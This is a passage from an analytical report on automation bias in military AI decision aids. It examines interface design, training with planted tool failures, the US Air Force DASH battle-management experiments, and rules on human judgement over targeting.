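The designs also take time. A 30-second wait before each of 100 recommendations adds up to 50 minutes. A crew facing an incoming missile can't wait at all. For a reviewer with 72 seconds per target, the wait would take up more than 40 per cent of that time, though the reviewer could spend the wait examining the picture.

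Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also has drawbacks. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) compared this order with the reverse in medical diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall but more easily misled when it was wrong. Those who answered first tended to stick to their own view if the AI disagreed, and to trust it too much in future if it agreed. Showing the advice first may therefore be better when the tool is much better than its users and an occasional wrong answer isn't disastrous.

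Whether people answer before or after seeing the machine's output may also explain a little of the gap between experiments with soldiers and reports from Gaza. The West Point cadets already had their own answers to defend when they received advice, whereas officers working through Lavender's list started with a name the software had already marked. But this can't explain much of the gap, because Holbrook's participants also answered first and still deferred to the robot.

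When software has found the target, it is hard to have an analyst judge it before seeing the software's answer. A targeting cell could still hide the database's label until the analyst has looked at a recent picture of the building and recorded what it appears to be. To accept a conflicting entry, an analyst who had typed "school" would have to explain why the entry was right and the picture wrong. The cell could reserve this procedure for buildings near where people live, since using it for every truck would take too long.

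### Realistic displays

People can also come to trust a display because it looks real. In 2005 Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John, who worked on displays for the US Navy, called this "naive realism". People expect a lifelike display to let them see the world accurately with little effort, so they prefer it even for tasks where a plainer one works better.

Trials of naval displays give some support to this. Realistic aircraft symbols in a three-dimensional view were harder to search than flat symbols, and the third dimension did not help users estimate altitude. Adding useful information to the symbols cut response times by roughly half in two tasks. A small arrow beside Flight 655's symbol, showing that it was climbing, would have helped the captain of the Vincennes more than a lifelike picture of the aircraft.

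Realism is a bigger problem in combat simulations, because the graphics usually have nothing to do with whether the result is right. A program could calculate losses with the wrong version of Lanchester's law and still show detailed tanks burning on accurately drawn hills. Accurate hills are evidence of good map data, but they don't help a planner tell a sound result from an unsound one. If they affect belief in the result at all, they will make the planner more likely to accept both.

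Graphics can still help planners notice errors in what the program makes units do, such as a column driving through a lake or Scales's hidden reconnaissance teams shooting at everyone who passes. An animation would be much less likely to expose a casualty rate that was double the correct figure. To find out how much realism misleads people, researchers could give planners the same mixture of sound and faulty results, some as plain tables and some as animated battles, and count how many faulty ones they accept in each form.

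### Showing more than one result

In the earlier Lanchester example, a planner who saw a single run couldn't tell that its outcome depended on a guess about the smaller side's effectiveness. If the program instead tried every value between 1.2 and 1.9 equally often, the larger side would win 52 per cent of the time under the square law, and the planner would see that either side could win.

The larger side would win 52 per cent of the time under the square law but only 7 per cent under the linear law. A display that ran the square law 10,000 times and reported only the 52 per cent would seem to account for uncertainty but would omit its biggest source, the choice of law. Showing the results of both laws side by side would be more useful than adding runs of either one.

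In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see the uncertainty in a threat estimate. They tested 36 American soldiers and included 29 of them in the analysis. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked towards each soldier, who had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy. Sometimes the display showed only a box around the figure. At other times, a bar or a row of ten dots above the figure also showed the estimated chance that it was an enemy. This estimate changed constantly and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

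The researchers expected the estimates to make soldiers more accurate, but found little evidence that they did. When the figure started far away and its camouflage was clearly that of one side, soldiers with only the box were cautious about calling it an enemy, and about 18 per cent of these calls were wrong. The share rose to about 33 per cent with the dots, and the bar had a similar effect. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the display when the soldiers' own view was poor.

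The figures of 18 and 33 per cent are rough, and their plausible ranges overlap considerably. Still, the difference is in the wrong direction for a device meant to prevent friendly fire. The soldiers relied on the device's estimate most at the distance where it was least accurate. They had sensibly tended to hold back when they couldn't see well, and a constantly changing estimate may have given them a reason to stop doing so.

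Displays of uncertainty may have a more modest benefit. In two studies of software for managing unmanned vehicles, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) found that people trusted the software more as it revealed more information, but that their trust rose no further when the display included uncertainty. This is at least a reasonable response to uncertainty.

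Planners have hours rather than seconds to study simulation results, and can ask what accounts for a range, so they may not react as the soldiers did. Their temptation is instead to pick the run that supports the plan they already favour. An interface could make this harder by prompting them to state, before they see any results, what result would make them change the plan.

### Showing where the data came from, and when

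A reliability figure or a confidence score comes from the tool's makers or from the tool itself. The source and date of the underlying data let the user look for mistakes that the tool can't detect. A classifier may assign 95 per cent confidence to its label for a building that has become a school since the picture was taken, but a reviewer who sees that the picture is seven years old has a reason to ask for a newer one.

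The way the interface presents the date matters. In the example based on the Iran strikes, only five of the 600 routine notices concerned buildings that had changed. Suppose the software instead compared each entry with the newest picture and flagged 30 entries, including four of those five. About one in every seven or eight flags would then reveal a real error, often enough to keep a reviewer looking, though the software would miss one changed building. The comparison would help the reviewer tell outdated entries from accurate ones, whereas a notice on every old entry mainly changes how readily the reviewer accepts entries overall. The check that Palantir added to Maven may work more like the comparison.

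People also have to open the information an interface offers. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023) on software for selecting job applicants. Participants who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling participants about possible errors made them check more, but emphasising their responsibility made no significant difference. They checked less when the dashboard combined the data into a few summary figures, although their decisions didn't get worse.

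If the same is true of targeting, a screen that shows officers the evidence and how the tool tends to fail will help more than one that reminds them they are accountable for each strike. For the school at Minab, that evidence would have been the database label and its date, next to the latest picture of the building.

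## Training, exercises and rules on human judgement

An interface can show a tool's error rate or the date of a picture, but people still have to look at that information and know what to do about it. Armed forces rely mostly on training for this. They can warn crews that a tool makes mistakes, or let crews be fooled by a few mistakes during practice. The evidence is better for the second method, though its benefit is narrower than trainers might hope.

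### Meeting the tool's failures in practice

Much of this evidence comes from psychologists in Berlin, who put engineering students in charge of a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, but they had other tasks at the same time.

In the best-known of these experiments, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008, students who had met the aid's failures in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 per cent of the participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. That is five of the 24 participants, too few to say much about whether the training also reduced such errors of commission. If the trained and untrained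 groups were the same size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five were untrained.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used 88 students. All of them had learned to find faults by hand, and the researchers told them always to check the aid's diagnosis. Half met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then worked properly for either 5 or 20 faults before giving everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end. The table shows how many followed it:

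| | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen it fail at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, the early failure cut errors of commission from 9 in 44 to 2 in 44, but nearly all of the difference comes from the shorter sessions. After two hours the groups were almost level, though the numbers are so small that this may be chance. The habit of checking lasted better. Throughout the two hours, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others. That result covers only two hours, whereas a soldier might go months between a training course and the first real failure.

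It is less clear whether such training also makes people reject correct advice. The students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and never fully recovered, and Dzindolet's students came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing errors. However, Reichenbach's students did not take detectably longer to decide, and checking a correct diagnosis should normally confirm it.

Even a small increase in the rejection of correct diagnoses could matter. Suppose an aid is right 99 per cent of the time and training cuts the share of wrong diagnoses that people follow from 20 to 5 per cent. In 1,000 diagnoses, that prevents 1.5 errors of commission. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the training does more harm than good once it makes people reject more than one extra correct diagnosis in 660. The 22 students who saw an early failure and then worked the longer session received only 440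 correct diagnoses in total, so an effect of that size would probably not have shown up.

### Lessons that don't carry over

People seem to learn about the particular failure they have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained some students with an aid that failed to announce two faults out of ten, and only told the others that it might fail. The first time the aid missed a fault after training, 18 per cent of the first group made an error of omission, compared with 80 per cent of the second. By the next miss, the second group's error rate had fallen to 22 per cent, nearly level with the first group's.

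The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of all the students followed it. Practice with missed faults made no difference. Students who had that practice had learned to watch the system when the aid was silent, but not to check its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, wrong diagnoses during training made students check diagnoses more carefully but didn't make them watch the system more closely between alarms.

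On this evidence, drills with false missile tracks would do little to prepare a crew for the loss of identification equipment, as happened on the Gettysburg. Trainers would have to stage each kind of failure separately, and they can only stage failures they anticipate.

General warnings seem even less effective. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If Reichenbach's result holds up, that conclusion is too pessimistic about practice with failures. But it is consistent with the results for her other students, a fifth of whom followed the wrong diagnosis despite a clear instruction to check.

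*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 85 per cent, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 per cent. Because the errors affected only half the cases, the loss on those was probably about twice the overall difference, or 23 percentage points. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped a good deal, but it clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from being misled.

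Trainers might also do better to spend less time on a tool's faults and more on how to work with it. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, had 30 teams operate a simulated drone with a supposed software pilot, played by a researcher in another room. Ten teams learned in training that the pilot was prone to mistakes and saw it malfunction. After five missions, these teams agreed more strongly than the others that they trusted the pilot, although a longer questionnaire found no clear difference. They coped with its failures no better than teams with ordinary training.

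Ten other teams had trained with a pilot that promptly shared and requested information, and they overcame more of the pilot's failures than the teams with ordinary training did. Some of the failures were obvious, such as repeatedly asking for information the pilot had already received, so the experiment probably tested teamwork more than vigilance.

### What West Point teaches

West Point introduces all its cadets to military technology and AI, including those studying English. Kahn and colleagues describe a programme that starts with basic concepts and then covers applied work with AI tools. The academy's 2024–25 theme, "The Human and the Machine", was about how officers should lead when machines do more of the work. The academy wants cadets to have "justified confidence", which is close to calibrated trust and means that the accuracy they expect from a system roughly matches its real accuracy.

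The experiment had no untaught cadets for comparison, so it cannot show that this teaching caused the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, as Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) claims. West Point also selects its students, and 59 per cent of the cadets had a scientific or technical education, compared with 36 per cent of the civilians. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", so the result would be weak evidence about other soldiers even if the teaching explained it.

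The academy could find out fairly easily by teaching the AI material to a randomly chosen half of a year group in the autumn and to the rest in the spring, and giving everyone the aircraft task in between. If the teaching does cut the share of wrong advice that cadets follow from 18 to 8 per cent, about 175 cadets in each half would usually be enough to show it. The course that supplied the volunteers had 529 cadets.

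### Simulators that teach the wrong odds

Practice can also teach people something false. A simulator session in which nothing happens looks like a waste of money, so scriptwriters have a good reason to include an attack every time. A crew that has fought off an attack in every drill may then expect one on patrol, and the Navy's investigator blamed that kind of expectation for the USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner. Grading can make the problem worse, because a crew that fires at everything gets full marks in a drill with ten attackers and no airliners.

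Trainers can't practically reproduce the real proportion of hostile tracks. If one track in 1,000 is hostile and each takes two minutes to assess, a crew would spend about 33 hours in the simulator for every attacker it met. It would be more practical to keep attacker-heavy drills for practising procedures, tell crews that the proportion is artificially high, and run separate sessions in which nearly every track is harmless and crews earn marks for holding fire.

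A simulated aid that never fails causes a similar problem, and ordinary practice may not correct it. If an aid is right 99 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of trainees will see no mistakes in their first 50 labels.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. All the radiologists had the same flawless start, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to their errors, but the results are a reason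 to be wary of training crews on automation that is flawless at first.

Trainers therefore have to plant failures during training, probably more than crews will meet in service. They should also tell crews the real failure rate. Otherwise, crews who train with an aid that misses a fifth of faults, as Bahner's did, might reasonably conclude that the real aid is nearly as bad.

### Exercises with battle managers and targeting staff

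In staff exercises, serving officers work with tools they might really use, but the organisers have mostly wanted to test the tools. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, produced courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base. After the first experiment, an Air Force colonel said that machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve decisions, according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025).

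In the July experiment, the software took less than ten seconds to produce a recommendation. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and describes the software as about as accurate as people. Breaking Defense (2025) added that not all the plans would have worked, and that Major General Robert Claude thought people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. At one minute per plan, an officer would need 100 hours to check 6,000.

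In the September experiment, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action and the software took less than one minute, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account. The Air Force judged the plans itself and found that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

This comparison favours the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents and data, and the company behind the best tool had converted all this material into a form its software could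 use. The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of several tools, whereas the 48 per cent seems to cover all the human plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps in making an executable plan.

Still, a gap that wide suggests that officers who must solve an unfamiliar problem quickly would do better with the best tool than without it, so refusing to use it would probably be under-reliance.

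DASH did not measure whether officers could tell workable plans from unworkable ones. Raees and Papangelis point out that people with an accurate tool can perform well just by complying with it. An officer who approved every plan from the best September tool without reading it would have been right 97 per cent of the time. With one of the July tools, which was right about 70 per cent of the time, the same officer would have approved about 30 bad plans in every 100. When the tool is good, this officer can't be distinguished from a careful one by speed and plan quality.

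Henley writes that trust in the software rose steadily during the September experiment, but the evidence is a few remarks from participants. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, initially sceptical, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Using such a tool for first drafts sounds sensible. To test whether officers' trust was calibrated, the Air Force would have to include plans it knew would fail (say, because a tanker couldn't reach the bombers in time) and count how many of these the officers caught and how many sound plans they rejected.

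The evidence from the 18th Airborne Corps' work with Maven has the same gap. The comparison with the 2003 targeting cell, which Kahn and colleagues take from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco, measured speed and staffing. It doesn't show how many of Maven's mistakes the Corps' twenty people would catch. The saving is a real achievement if the comparison is fair, though two decades of improvements in sensors and communications presumably also helped.

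### What the rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate". Its procedural requirements are easier to check, and include realistic testing, training for operators, and approval of certain weapons by senior officials before development and again before use. Because the directive is about weapons, it largely excludes software that only proposes targets for a person to approve, which is the kind described in most of the reports from Gaza and Iran.

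By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under the clause that Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limitations and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration isn't legally binding, and an inspector could check little more than whether officers had attended a course, as the doctors in Pakistan had.

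A UN expert group has been negotiating over autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its provisional text of May 2025 tells states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". "Detect" is potentially the most useful word in any of these documents, because a state can't detect automation bias without measuring how its people respond when a system's output is wrong. But the "or" allows a state to mitigate the bias without detecting it, and "as much as possible" would excuse almost any result.

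*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports a more recent understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who held talks in Shenzhen that month. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order told federal agencies to call AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*, November 2026.) US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks recorded this agreement, so there is no text to hold either country to. Even a written agreement in these terms would be satisfied by an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man.

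A rule could set a standard for results instead. Suppose an army plants 50 false targets in each targeting cell's exercises and requires the cell to reject at least three-quarters of them. If a cell rejects 45, its true rate is probably between 78 and 97 per cent, which is above the standard. The cell would also have to approve most of the genuine targets, or it could pass by rejecting everything. An article in War on the Rocks makes a related proposal, that armed forces monitor the performance of operators as well as of the AI, much as some cars use cameras to check that drivers are paying attention.

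Requiring reviewers to open certain documents and logging whether they did would be simpler, but the log would not show whether they took in what they read. Eleven students in Reichenbach's experiment followed the wrong diagnosis, and five of them would have passed such a check because they had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Most of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in.

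### Command culture and the cost of checking

Balis and O'Neill argue that more human oversight of the technology won't prevent misuse, and that trust also depends on command structure, culture and leadership. They want commanders to understand AI well enough to challenge it, and armed forces to rethink the size, location and staffing of headquarters. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise treats organisations as one influence on automation bias, alongside users and technical design. Kahn and colleagues accept that if people are following an army's procedures when they trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with senior levels of the organisation and not with the operator's bias.

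A course on automation bias would not have helped the KGB officers in London who reported signs of a war they didn't expect, because it would not have changed what Moscow praised. Culture is much harder to inspect than a training record, but an inspector could at least count how often junior staff stopped or delayed a strike and how often a superior overruled them, and check whether the staff who did so still got promoted.

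The usual objection to adding checks is that they sacrifice the speed that made the software worth having, perhaps giving an advantage to an enemy who skips them. Balis and O'Neill have some sympathy with this objection because they think too many people still do military tasks that technology can do better and faster.

Judging by the DASH figures, an officer can often check a software-generated plan and still finish sooner than people working without software. If software takes one minute to produce a plan and an officer takes five to check it, the plan is ready in six minutes, less than a third of the time people took without software. The number of bad plans the officer catches depends on the tool's accuracy. Checking 100 plans would take a little over eight hours. With the best September tool, this would uncover at most three bad plans, at nearly three hours' work for each. With a tool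 that is right 70 per cent of the time, it could uncover 30, at about 17 minutes each. Three hours of checking is far easier to justify when it prevents a strike on a school than when it catches a bad plan for moving some transport aircraft.

An incoming missile leaves less than five minutes, so commanders have to do most of the checking beforehand, when they choose the system's rules for classifying targets and decide whether it may fire by itself.
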